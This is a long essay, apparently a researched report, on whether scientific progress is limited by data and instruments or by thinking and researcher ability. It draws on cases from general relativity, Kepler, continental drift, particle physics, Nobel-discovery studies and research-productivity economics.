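Whether the wait held up progress depends on what counts as progress. Einstein and a few others kept working on general relativity without the eclipse result. Karl Schwarzschild, for example, found an exact solution of Einstein's equations by January 1916. But most physicists were not working on the theory. Eisenstaedt (2015) counted 10 publications on it in 1916 and 42 in 1920, although the end of the war must explain some of the increase.

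The number then fell to 4 in 1945. *The renaissance of General Relativity* (Blum, Lalli and Renn, 2016) argues that the theory stagnated for about thirty years. *A golden age of general relativity?* (Goenner, 2017) disputes this, arguing that only the Second World War interrupted research, but agrees that broad-scale research began only after 1945. Brush blames the decline partly on a lack of convincing new tests. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, measurements of light bending before 1960 were accurate to 10–20% at best. The redshift remained in dispute until a laboratory experiment in 1960. If a shortage of data held the theory back, it did so mostly after 1919, in years that the article leaves out.

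The revival began in the mid-1950s, before most of the new tests, so better data can't fully explain it. Blum and colleagues attribute it largely to more money, more young researchers and regular conferences. Some of the research needed no new observations. In 1963, for instance, Roy Kerr worked out the equations for a rotating black hole without using astronomical data.

The article also suggests that a faster-thinking civilisation could have found quicker tests, such as looking for black holes or comparing clocks on satellites. The satellite test might take less than a day, but it requires satellites and atomic clocks, and neither existed in 1915.

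### Other predictions and how long they waited

General relativity is one of many cases in which theorists went first. The table gives some of the best-known successes and failures.

| Prediction | Proposed | Outcome | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | August 1846 | Found in September 1846 | 23 days |
| Vulcan, a planet inside Mercury's orbit | 1859 | Never found, and unnecessary after 1915 | 56 years |
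| Light bending of about 1.7 arcseconds | November 1915 | Measured in May 1919 | 3.5 years |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | Detected in 2015 | 99 years |
| Positron | 1931 | Found in 1932 | 1 year |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | Found in 2012 | 48 years |
| Proton decay at the rate given by the simplest unified theory | 1974 | Ruled out by 1983 | 9 years |
| Supersymmetric particles slightly heavier than the Higgs boson | 1981 | Not found by 2012 or since | 31 years or more |

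Urbain Le Verrier used the same method to propose two unseen planets, Neptune and Vulcan, but only Neptune exists. Uranus was straying from its calculated path, and Le Verrier worked out where another planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night he looked. In 1859 Le Verrier tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in a similar way, with a planet or a group of small bodies closer to the Sun. An amateur astronomer then reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun's disc. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but the discrepancy came from an error in Newton's law of gravity.

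The positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, shows that predicting a particle doesn't always speed up its discovery. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron, published in 1928, had extra solutions that seemed to describe positive particles. He first thought they were protons, and proposed a new particle only in 1931. Carl Anderson discovered it the next year in photographs of cosmic rays, but he was not testing Dirac's idea and would presumably have found the particle without it.

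Gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, were detected nearly a century after they were predicted. The delay was partly because they are extraordinarily hard to detect, but also because theorists were unsure whether they existed. Blum and colleagues describe how Einstein first thought his theory ruled them out, then derived an incorrect formula for them in 1916 and corrected most of it in 1918. In 1936 he wrote a paper arguing that they did not exist, but a referee spotted a mistake. Physicists were still confused about them in the mid-1950s, and needed better reasoning before anyone could design a sensible detector.

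The simplest unified theory, which Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, treats three of the four fundamental forces as forms of a single force. It predicts that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10^31 years. Physicists can test this without waiting that long by watching many protons at once. About 3,300 tonnes of water contain 10^33 protons, so at least about a hundred should decay each year. In 1983, physicists reported that an experiment of that size in an Ohio salt mine had detected no decays in its first 80 days. Protons may still decay, but much more slowly, as some more complicated theories predict.

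In the theory of supersymmetry, every known particle has a partner, which is heavier in most versions of the theory. Physicists hoped supersymmetry would explain why the Higgs boson is so much lighter than their calculations suggested. In *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, Wolchover (2026) traces the expectation that new particles would be only slightly heavier than the Higgs to a 1981 argument by Edward Witten. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva had enough energy to make these particles, but they did not appear.

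### Why the successes mislead

Successful predictions are much more likely to become famous than failed ones, so we can't infer the success rate of such predictions from the five successes and three failures in the table. Textbooks explain general relativity because it is correct, and rarely mention Nordström's or Whitehead's theory of gravity. If theorists proposed a hundred plausible theories and five turned out to be right, a student who read only about those five would conclude that pure thought nearly always works.

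Failures are also harder to date. Anderson's photograph settled the existence of the positron in 1932, but no single result can refute supersymmetry as a whole, because theorists can always suppose the new particles are heavier. The waiting times are biased too, because the table leaves out correct theories that are still untested. A table made in 2011 would have omitted both the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, the two successes with the longest waits.

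Some apparent successes were also accidents. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld used special relativity and Niels Bohr's model of the atom to derive a formula that predicted small details in the light that atoms emit, and an experiment confirmed it. Brush recounts that physicists considered this important evidence for Bohr's model until about 1925, when quantum mechanics replaced the model and gave the same formula for different reasons.

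Einstein's later work can be usefully compared with his work on general relativity because the thinker is the same. For roughly the last thirty years of his life, he looked for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and he never found one that worked. He again tried to generalise geometry, but according to Blum and colleagues, this search lacked the kind of physical experience and thought experiments that had led him to general relativity. He had nothing comparable to the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. His age and isolation may also have mattered, but his failure suggests that even exceptional talent needs the right facts to work on.

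### What the successful theories had in common

Einstein's theory and the prediction of the Higgs boson both had to fit a large amount of existing evidence. The Higgs was part of the Standard Model, the set of equations from the 1970s that describes the known particles and the forces between them, apart from gravity. By 2012 experiments had confirmed so many of the model's other predictions that, as Wolchover writes, there was already little doubt the particle existed.

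Having few adjustable numbers also helped, because it made agreement with known facts more impressive. If general relativity had given 18 arcseconds for Mercury, nobody could have repaired it by changing a constant. The simplest version of supersymmetry that includes all the known particles has more than a hundred extra adjustable numbers. It fits existing data easily, but so would many theories with that many adjustable numbers.

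But a theory with few free choices can still be wrong. The simplest unified theory had very few, and its precise predictions let physicists rule it out within a decade, while parts of supersymmetry remain untested after four. The unified theory also assumed that the known forces would behave predictably up to energies about a trillion times higher than any physicists had studied. Einstein's prediction for Mercury relied on a much smaller step, since Newton's law already described the planet's orbit almost perfectly.

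Neither feature would have distinguished Neptune from Vulcan very well in advance. Both times, Le Verrier trusted Newton's law, with good reason, and could choose the unseen planet's orbit to fit the data. Astronomers had some reason to doubt Vulcan, because a planet large enough to disturb Mercury should have been easy to see during eclipses, but they still had to look to find out whether it existed.

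### Particle physics today

Kelly and Amodei both used particle physics as an example of a field limited by data, and it still is. The Standard Model doesn't explain dark matter, or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, so physicists know that it is incomplete. Yet Wolchover reports that the more precise the collider's results become, the better they match the model. New particles might be up to a million billion times too heavy for the collider to produce. Theories in which they are far too heavy can predict almost the same results for every collision it can create, so many different theories fit the data. The physicist Mikhail Shifman asked in 2012 how physicists could "guess something about nature" without guidance from experiments.

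Some of the clues physicists had are disappearing. For decades the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, seemed to behave slightly differently in a magnetic field than the Standard Model predicts. Penn State's *Particle thought to break physics followed rules all along* (2026) describes a new calculation showing that the discrepancy came from the earlier predictions. Better reasoning removed a reason to look for new particles, although Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* notes that the new calculations conflict with other experimental results. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine also reported that experiments had ended hopes of finding the sterile neutrino, a hypothetical particle whose existence decades of odd results had seemed to support.

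More thinking could still help in some ways. Matt Strassler, a physicist affiliated with Harvard, told Wolchover that traces of unfamiliar, lightweight particles might be hidden in unexplored parts of the collider's data. AI already sorts the debris from collisions more accurately than earlier software did. Other theorists are trying to rewrite the equations of particle physics in a new mathematical form, which might also apply to gravity.

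Data at higher energies will take much longer to get. European physicists want to build a 91-kilometre collider, but its funders will not decide before 2028. It would begin colliding protons at about seven times the present energy only near the end of the century. An American plan to collide muons would take about 30 years and cost $10–20 billion. Neither machine is certain to discover anything, whereas the Large Hadron Collider was almost sure to find the Higgs.

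Jared Kaplan, a former particle physicist who co-founded Anthropic, thinks such plans are "kind of irrelevant", because in ten years AI will be building the colliders. He gave about a 50% chance that within two or three years AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists and write papers as good as Witten's. Such AI could produce many more theories like the one Witten's argument supported in 1981, which physicists couldn't test until they had built the Large Hadron Collider.

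## How often does discovery wait for a new instrument or measurement?

When Johannes Kepler began working on the orbit of Mars in 1600, the measurements he needed already existed, an advantage that today's particle physicists lack. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded the positions of the planets for more than twenty years, mostly from an observatory that the Danish king paid for. Brahe worked before the telescope was invented, but his instruments were very large and he checked them against one another. His positions were usually correct to within one or two arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), whereas earlier astronomers were often wrong by about ten. Tao told Patel that this extra accuracy was essential to Kepler's discoveries.

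### Kepler and Brahe's data

Kepler first wanted the data for a different theory. In 1596 he had proposed that the planets move on six nested spheres, with one of the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitting exactly between each sphere and the next. This would explain why there were six planets, the number then known. Kepler put the cube between Saturn and Jupiter. A sphere that touches a cube's corners is √3, or about 1.73, times as wide as one that just fits inside it, but Saturn is on average 1.83 times as far from the Sun as Jupiter. Kepler gave the spheres some thickness, because each planet's distance varies, and tried other adjustments. According to Tao, the theory was still wrong by around 10%. Kepler never quite gave it up, and he published it again in 1621.

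For Mars, Kepler began with a circular orbit, as astronomers had always done. He put the Sun slightly to one side of the centre and assumed that Mars would appear to move at a steady rate when seen from the equant, a point equally far from the centre on the other side. This model disagreed with Brahe's observations by up to eight arcminutes. In *Astronomia Nova* (1609), Kepler wrote that Ptolemy could have overlooked such an error, since his observations were accurate only to ten arcminutes, but that nobody with Brahe's data could. Kepler abandoned the circle and eventually found that Mars moves in an ellipse.

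The misfit depends on e, which measures how elongated an orbit is. The directions from the Sun to a planet given by the circle with an equant and by the true ellipse differ by at most about e²/4 radians. For Mars, e is 0.093, so the greatest difference is 0.0022 radians, or 7.5 arcminutes. It is only about 2 arcminutes for Jupiter and a quarter of an arcminute for the Earth. Brahe's data would hardly have distinguished the two theories for Jupiter or the Earth, and the older data could not distinguish them even for Mars.

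A better mathematician might have tried averaging many of the older observations, but this would have reduced only their random errors. Averaging a hundred observations would have reduced a random error of ten arcminutes to one. Astronomers measured planets against the stars, though, and averaging would not have revealed that the longitudes in Ptolemy's star catalogue were all too small by about a degree.

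The new measurements took a fixed amount of time because they depended on the planets' orbits. Kepler relied on observations made when the Earth passed between the Sun and Mars, because Mars then lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun. This happens about every 26 months, and Brahe observed it ten times between 1580 and 1600. In 1605, after about five years of work, Kepler found that Mars's orbit is an ellipse. He spent some of those years waiting for data, because Brahe showed him only a little at a time. Kepler took the rest after Brahe died in 1601.

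### Two laws from six planets

Kepler published his third law in 1619. If T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, then

T² = a³.

Jupiter's average distance from the Sun is 5.203 times Earth's. The cube of 5.203 is 140.9, and the square root of that is 11.87, so by Kepler's third law Jupiter should take 11.87 years to orbit the Sun. It actually takes 11.86.

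Bode's law gives the distances themselves:

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Neptune should have n = 7 and a distance of 38.8. Its real distance is 30.07, so the prediction is 29% too high. Kepler's law says that a planet at 30.07 should take 164.9 years to go round the Sun, and Neptune takes 164.8.

The six planets known to Kepler supported his third law much more strongly than they supported Bode's law, though Tao thinks Kepler was lucky because six data points are too few for a reliable conclusion. Kepler had to choose only one number, the exponent on a planet's distance from the Sun, and his law then matched every planet to within about 1%. Bode's law has three adjustable numbers and still misses Mars and Saturn by about 5%. It also requires a gap between Mars and Jupiter, and it gives the right distance for Mercury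 only if the second term of its formula is left out. A careful reasoner could have trusted Kepler's law more than Bode's before anyone discovered another planet.

New data could then strengthen that judgement. Galileo had discovered four moons of Jupiter with a telescope in 1610, and Kepler soon found that his law held for them too. Callisto, for example, is 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io. The law predicts it will take 9.4 times as long to orbit, and it does.

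### Two ideas that came before the instruments

Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should seem to shift against more distant ones as the Earth moves along its orbit, an effect called parallax. Nobody could see any shift. Patel points out that Aristarchus could be right only if the stars were extremely far away, which they are.

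Brahe looked for the shift too. He would have noticed one of about an arcminute but saw none, so if the Earth moved, the stars had to be at least 7,000 times as far away as the Sun. He thought this absurd and concluded that the Earth stood still. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni, using a telescope whose lens was cut in half so that he could compare two images precisely. Over a year the star appears to move back and forth by about 0.6 arcseconds, a hundredth of the smallest shift Brahe could have seen.

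Astronomers first measured stellar parallax some 2,100 years after someone proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun, but they accepted the idea much sooner because other evidence supported it. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions better than any theory with a stationary Earth, and Newton explained why the planets moved that way. In the 1720s James Bradley looked for parallax and instead found that all stars shift by up to 20 arcseconds because the Earth's motion changes the direction their light appears to come from. A field can therefore progress without a particular measurement if someone can think of another consequence of the theory to check.

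The acceptance of continental drift also waited for new instruments. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and have matching rocks and fossils. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because Wegener could not name a force strong enough to move a continent. Nobody could measure the movement either, because the Atlantic widens by only about 2.5 centimetres a year, or little more than a metre over the next fifty years.

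The decisive evidence for continental drift came from the sea floor. After the Second World War, researchers mapped it from ships with echo sounders and with magnetometers, which navies had used to hunt submarines. By 1961 geophysicists had published maps of long magnetic stripes in the rock of the Pacific floor. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that molten rock rises at a ridge, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves away on both sides. Since the field occasionally reverses, this should produce matching stripes on either side of the ridge. Researchers later found them, and most geologists had changed their minds about drift by the end of the decade.

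By this history's rule for dating delays, only about two of those fifty years were spent waiting for new thinking. But better judgement could have helped earlier. By 1931 Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth could carry the continents, which answered the main objection to continental drift. Wegener's evidence from fossils and rocks was good enough to justify surveying the sea floor, although nobody had the equipment to do it well until the 1940s and 1950s.

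### Krauss's study of major discoveries

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried to study all major discoveries in the same way. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 discoveries, made up of all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022 and 228 others from seven books about the greatest scientists and discoveries. Krauss used the main publication for each discovery to record whether the scientists had collected observations, run an experiment, tested a hypothesis, or used what he calls a sophisticated method or instrument.

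Observation played a part in 94% of the discoveries, hypothesis testing in 81% and experiment in 75%. Every Nobel-winning discovery relied on a sophisticated method or instrument. Krauss concludes that discovery in contemporary science requires such tools.

That result depends heavily on Krauss's definition of a tool, which covers anything that extends people's senses or cognitive abilities, including mathematics and statistics. Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes therefore counts as a discovery made with a tool, though Penrose collected no data. A more useful figure for the dispute about thinking and data is the 6% of discoveries, including Penrose's, that used neither observation nor experiment. This probably understates how much people have discovered by thought alone, because in some of the other 94%, scientists mainly reinterpreted other people's observations. For example,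 Krauss lists the structure of DNA as an observational discovery because James Watson and Francis Crick used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images.

The study also has no comparison group. Nearly all modern scientists use statistics or complex instruments, including those who discover nothing important, so we would expect discoverers to use them too. Timing is better evidence, because if discoveries were waiting for tools, they should come soon after the tools that made them possible.

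Discovery often waits for a new tool, according to AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, a summary of another of Krauss's papers. In 25% of Nobel-winning cases the discoverers had invented the tool themselves, in 47% they had adopted somebody else's, and in 28% the tool was the discovery. The average gap between a tool and the discovery was 30 years in the 19th century, but 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. This suggests that in about half of recent cases, evidence had little time to go unexplained. In the other half, the tool had been available for longer, so something else was missing, which may have been an idea, money, or a second tool.

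The gap also depends on which tool one counts. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) examines a similar list of major discoveries and finds that scientists reported a moment of chance in about one in six. It argues that most of these chance discoveries came soon after a new tool, so other researchers would have made them too. One example is the first planet found around a Sun-like star, which astronomers detected in 1995 with a spectrograph about two years old. X-rays, another of its examples, fit the argument less well. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895 with a discharge tube, but physicists had been using similar tubes for about twenty years, and some had noticed that photographic plates stored nearby went foggy.

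Scientists are putting more effort into tools. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a program to recognise papers whose main contribution is a new method, and applied it to more than three million articles. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the share grew by 0.11 percentage points a year until 1988, and then by 3.42 points a year until 1991. They attribute the rise largely to cheap computers and the growth of large data sets. If they are right, many of the new methods are ways of analysing data, which help scientists more with thinking than with measuring.

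### Tools or ideas?

Historians and scientists argued about this long before Krauss's count. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described the great changes in science as changes of ideas. In his account, scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until so many results fail to fit that they adopt a new one.

Rickard (2022), in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, reproduces part of a talk in which the physicist Freeman Dyson said that new tools cause scientific revolutions more often than new concepts do. Dyson thought Kuhn had misled a generation of readers, and said Kuhn had relied on a single example, the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. That last criticism was unfair, since Kuhn also wrote at length about Copernicus and Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry. But Dyson's distinction between tools and concepts is useful. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), he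 wrote that concept-driven revolutions explain old things in new ways, while tool-driven revolutions discover new things that people then have to explain. He counted seven concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years and about twenty tool-driven ones.

Dyson gave no rule for what counts as a revolution, so his ratio is only an informed opinion. Kepler's work is also hard to put in either group, because it explained old things in a new way but depended on Brahe's better measurements of them.

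*Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, takes Dyson's side, using the history of crystallography as an example. It recommends *Image and Logic* (1997) by the historian Peter Galison, whose view is more moderate than Dyson's. Galison describes theorists, experimenters and instrument builders as partly separate communities whose work changes at different times, and none of them always leads.

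*Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* uses data on more than 750 major discoveries to argue against Kuhn's view that science advances through revolutions. Scientists later abandoned only 1% of these discoveries, which suggests that knowledge mostly accumulates. But lists of great discoveries, like textbooks, mostly leave out failed theories, such as the once common theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often scientists replace their ideas.

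### How quickly a field can test its ideas

Particle physicists can wait decades for evidence, while some other researchers get it the same afternoon. Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, argues that such differences largely determine how fast each science advances. Researchers learn most when their tests are accurate, fast, cheap and easy to run in parallel. These advantages can only partly make up for one another. For example, researchers learn little from a fast test if its results are mostly noise.

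Programmers often see within seconds whether their code works. Chemists may wait hours or days, and doctors may wait years for the results of a clinical trial. Spescha cites Galison's finding that particle physics experiments took several months before the Second World War and later came to take many years. Early experimenters built their own apparatus and could keep changing it, which is nearly impossible with a large collider.

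Engineers have a further advantage because a machine is subject to the laws of nature whether or not its builders understand them. If they make a wrong assumption about a material, the machine breaks. An economist who fits the wrong statistical model still gets a neat result, with no sign of the error. Spescha thinks this difference is why engineering and computer science have advanced faster than the social sciences.

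The paper supports this with examples rather than measurements of how fast different fields progress. Astronomy fits poorly with Spescha's prediction that progress will slow as the objects a science studies become more remote, since Kepler found exact laws for planets he could neither touch nor experiment on. He could do so because the planets' motions repeat and they hardly disturb one another. Economies are far more complex, so economists' difficulties may come as much from that complexity as from slow testing.

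Spescha also argues that engineers who can run thousands of simulated trials need less ingenuity in choosing them, whereas researchers who wait years for a result must think through every step in advance. Greater intelligence might therefore save the most time in the slowest fields, where each badly chosen test wastes years. If trials run one after another and each lasts four years, a group that chooses well enough to find a working treatment in two trials instead of five would finish in 8 years instead of 20.

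### What does a new instrument depend on?

The main reply to Dyson and Krauss is that instruments are themselves products of thought, so better minds might produce them sooner.

Some of Krauss's own evidence supports this reply. In *Discovery tools* (2026), Krauss looked at the ten methods and instruments that have contributed to the most Nobel-winning discoveries. Most of the inventors were not yet well known, and they were usually trying to fix a fault in an existing tool. Six of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. X-ray diffraction, which scientists use to work out the structure of crystals and molecules, required an X-ray tube, a crystal and a photographic plate. Physicists had all three by the end of 1895, but Max von Laue did not think of combining them until 1912. Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review of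 a book by Krauss, suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science.

But the costs don't include everything the inventors got from other people. Kary Mullis said that PCR, his method for copying a piece of DNA millions of times, needed only a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat. The reagents included an enzyme that biochemists had isolated in the 1950s, and short strands of DNA made to order, which had only recently become easy to produce.

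The particle accelerator shows how the balance between ideas and equipment can change as an instrument develops. Around 1929 the American physicist Ernest Lawrence saw that he could give a particle a lot of energy without an enormous voltage. A magnet could bend the particle's path into a spiral, so that a modest voltage could push it repeatedly. Krauss puts the cost of the first prototype at $25, or $467 in 2025 prices. A larger version cost about a hundred times as much. For a still larger one, Lawrence used an 80-ton magnet that a radio company had built for a transmitter and no longer needed. He could not have tried his idea on that scale without the radio industry.

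At high energies, size matters more. The energy that a ring can give a proton is approximately

E = 0.3 × B × R,

where E is in billions of electronvolts (GeV), B is the strength of the magnets in teslas, and R is the radius of the curve in metres. The Large Hadron Collider's magnets have a strength of 8.3 teslas and bend the protons around a curve with a radius of 2,800 metres, which gives about 7,000 GeV. To double that, physicists would have to double the strength of the magnets, which requires better materials, or double the size of the ring, which requires much more money.

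A good idea can greatly reduce the size of the machine an experiment needs. When a fast proton hits one at rest, most of its energy carries the debris forward. Only about √(1.88 × E) GeV is left for making new particles, where E is the fast proton's energy in GeV. At 7,000 GeV, that is about 115 GeV. If two such protons collide head-on, all 14,000 GeV is available. To get as much from a stationary target with the same magnets, physicists would need a ring about 400,000 kilometres around, ten times the circumference of the Earth.

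Rolf Widerøe, the Norwegian engineer whose earlier work had inspired Lawrence, thought of colliding two beams of particles in 1943. Physicists first did it with protons in 1971, after learning to keep dense beams circulating for hours in a nearly perfect vacuum. European governments approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, more than 50 years after Widerøe's idea, and the machine took another 15 years to build and produce its first collisions.

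## Do abler researchers, or more of them, bring discoveries forward?

If instruments are partly products of thought, abler researchers, or more of them, might bring forward both theories and the instruments that test them. There is some evidence about the effects of ability and numbers, because researchers already differ in ability and the world has far more of them than it had fifty years ago.

### Ability among the very able

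The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils try to solve six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later mathematics careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

After allowing for country and year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. A difference of one standard deviation went with about a third more papers and nearly 60% more citations. Rare achievements were even more strongly associated with the score. Only about 1% of participants later spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field, and 11 extra points went with a chance about 1.1 percentage points higher, roughly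 double. Gold medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. That last figure rests on very few people, since only about nine participants (0.2%) won the medal.

Olympiad problems have known solutions and a time limit, whereas researchers have to choose their own problems and may spend years on one. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes the mathematician Goro Shimura, who thought that serious young mathematicians would lose nothing by ignoring the contest. The correlation suggests that the contest still measures something useful in research, though this may be training as much as inborn ability. High scores might also help people get into better universities.

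Opportunity seems to matter. Among people with the same score, those from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers than those from high-income countries and received 56% fewer citations. The gap in papers is about as large as the gap between people from the same country who scored 13 points apart. Agarwal and Gaule could not tell how much of the gap came from worse universities, a lack of money or different career preferences.

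The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers more fields. Since 1971 it has followed children who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, at about 12 or 13. Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish among the ablest children. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, report that 30% of those who scored at least 500 in mathematics or verbal reasoning, about the top 1 in 200, later earned a doctorate, as did 50% of those who scored at least 700, about the top 1 in 10,000. About 1% of Americans earn a doctorate, counting those in law and medicine, as the study does.

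Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, counted 817 patents among 2,409 participants. Eighteen participants had tenure-track posts in science, mathematics or engineering at one of the top 50 American universities. Their average mathematics score as children was 697, and even the lowest, 580, was higher than those of more than 60% of the participants.

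Good universities could explain some of this, because they admit people with high scores and then give them better supervisors and laboratories. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compared people whose highest degree was at the same level. Among 1,586 people in the top 1% of ability, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with childhood score at every degree level. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report similar results after also accounting for the quality of the university, and conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops mattering.

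These controls leave out ambition and family support. The study also helped its participants, including through summer courses in which the highest scorers could learn at least twice as much as the others. Exceptional ability did not lead most participants into research. Of 320 participants in the top 1 in 10,000, only 24% had published a peer-reviewed paper, though 15% held a patent, compared with about 1% of the general population.

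Both studies count what each person achieved, not how soon a discovery was made. A patent goes to whoever applies first, and there are at most four Fields Medals every four years. If a medallist had become a banker, somebody else might have proved the same theorem a year later, or only after fifty years.

### Less progress from each researcher

Adding researchers has not speeded up progress in proportion. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from the equation

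growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. By 2014, maintaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed, on average, less than one-eighteenth as much to it. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in researchers' productivity at 6.8% a year, which means it halves about every ten years.

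Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every industry and product group they examined. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, mentions a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that found the same outside the United States.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, asks why anyone should expect exponential growth to be normal. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times, and the last doubling added a million times as many as the first. Measured by transistors added, each researcher had become more than 50,000 times as productive. Both measures are valid, but the percentage measure is the relevant one for estimating how much extra effort would double the pace, because it shows that the next doubling takes more effort than the last.

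Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. If ten companies each solve the same problem in secret, they put in ten times the effort for one solution, even if the problem is no harder than before. Chip companies also spend research money on goals other than density, such as using less power.

### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Jones, proposed one reason why researchers might achieve less. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can study for longer, or they can specialise and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones found signs of both among American inventors, who over time became older when they first patented something, moved between fields less, and worked in larger teams. His *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that the age at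 which Nobel laureates and famous inventors did their great work rose by about six years during the 20th century, while the age at which they began producing important ideas rose by about eight.

Longer training can explain only a small part of the fall in productivity. A researcher who starts at 33 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses 8 of 40 working years, or 20%, whereas an 18-fold fall in productivity is a loss of 94%. Specialisation might reduce productivity much more, because nobody may think of an idea that combines two fields when each researcher knows only one of them, as probably happened with fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

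If the burden of knowledge is the main cause of falling productivity, science is limited by thinking, and a mind that could absorb several fields quickly would help a great deal. But productivity would also fall if science were running out of easily collected data. Researchers make the easy measurements first, so later ones need more expensive equipment. To print finer circuits, for example, chip makers needed light with a shorter wavelength. Researchers first experimented with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s, and the first chips made with it went on sale in 2019.

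Bloom and colleagues' method cannot distinguish an industry whose scientists are struggling with harder theory from one whose scientists are paying for bigger machines. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so an expensive machine counts as many researchers. Both industries would therefore show falling productivity.

A better test would change the supply of thought while the supply of data stayed the same. Something like this happened in mathematics, which needs hardly any data, when many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1991. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), cited by Agarwal and Gaule, found that the newcomers displaced Americans who worked on similar subjects. They saw no evidence that the total output of American mathematics had grown much. The number of university posts had not risen to match the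 number of mathematicians, so the bottleneck was posts rather than thought or data. The result might have been different if the added researchers had not needed posts.

### What one mind changes

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection before Darwin had published it. Ogburn and Thomas argued that such discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. If so, removing one discoverer would usually make little difference.

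Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries appeared to be single because others working on them stopped once they heard the news. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

A list of multiple discoveries can't directly show how many discoveries had only one discoverer, but the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate it in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined blindfolded people reaching for apples on a tree. Some apples are touched by several hands, some by one and some by none. If an average of λ people find each possible discovery before the news spreads, the chance that exactly n people find it is

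λⁿe^(−λ) / n!.

In this model, the number of discoveries with three discoverers divided by the number with two is λ/3. Merton's figures give 51/179, or 0.285, so λ is about 0.85. That would mean two or more people find 21% of the possible discoveries, one person finds 36%, and nobody finds the other 43% in that period. Most discoveries would then have a single discoverer, contrary to Merton's view. Doubling the number of researchers would raise λ to 1.7 and cut the share nobody finds to 18%.

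The model treats every discovery as equally easy to find, which is false. It predicts that about two of Merton's cases would have five or more discoverers, but 17 did. Some discoveries must be much easier than average, so others are probably much harder, and finding those may depend heavily on whether the right person is looking. Merton's list also counts ideas that were only roughly alike as the same discovery.

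Merton thought that ability mattered. He and Barber examined about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses and found 32 discoveries that other scientists, 30 in all, had also made. In Merton's view, a genius does what would otherwise take many less gifted people. Without Kelvin, each of the 32 discoveries might have come only slightly later, but the small delays would have added up across physics.

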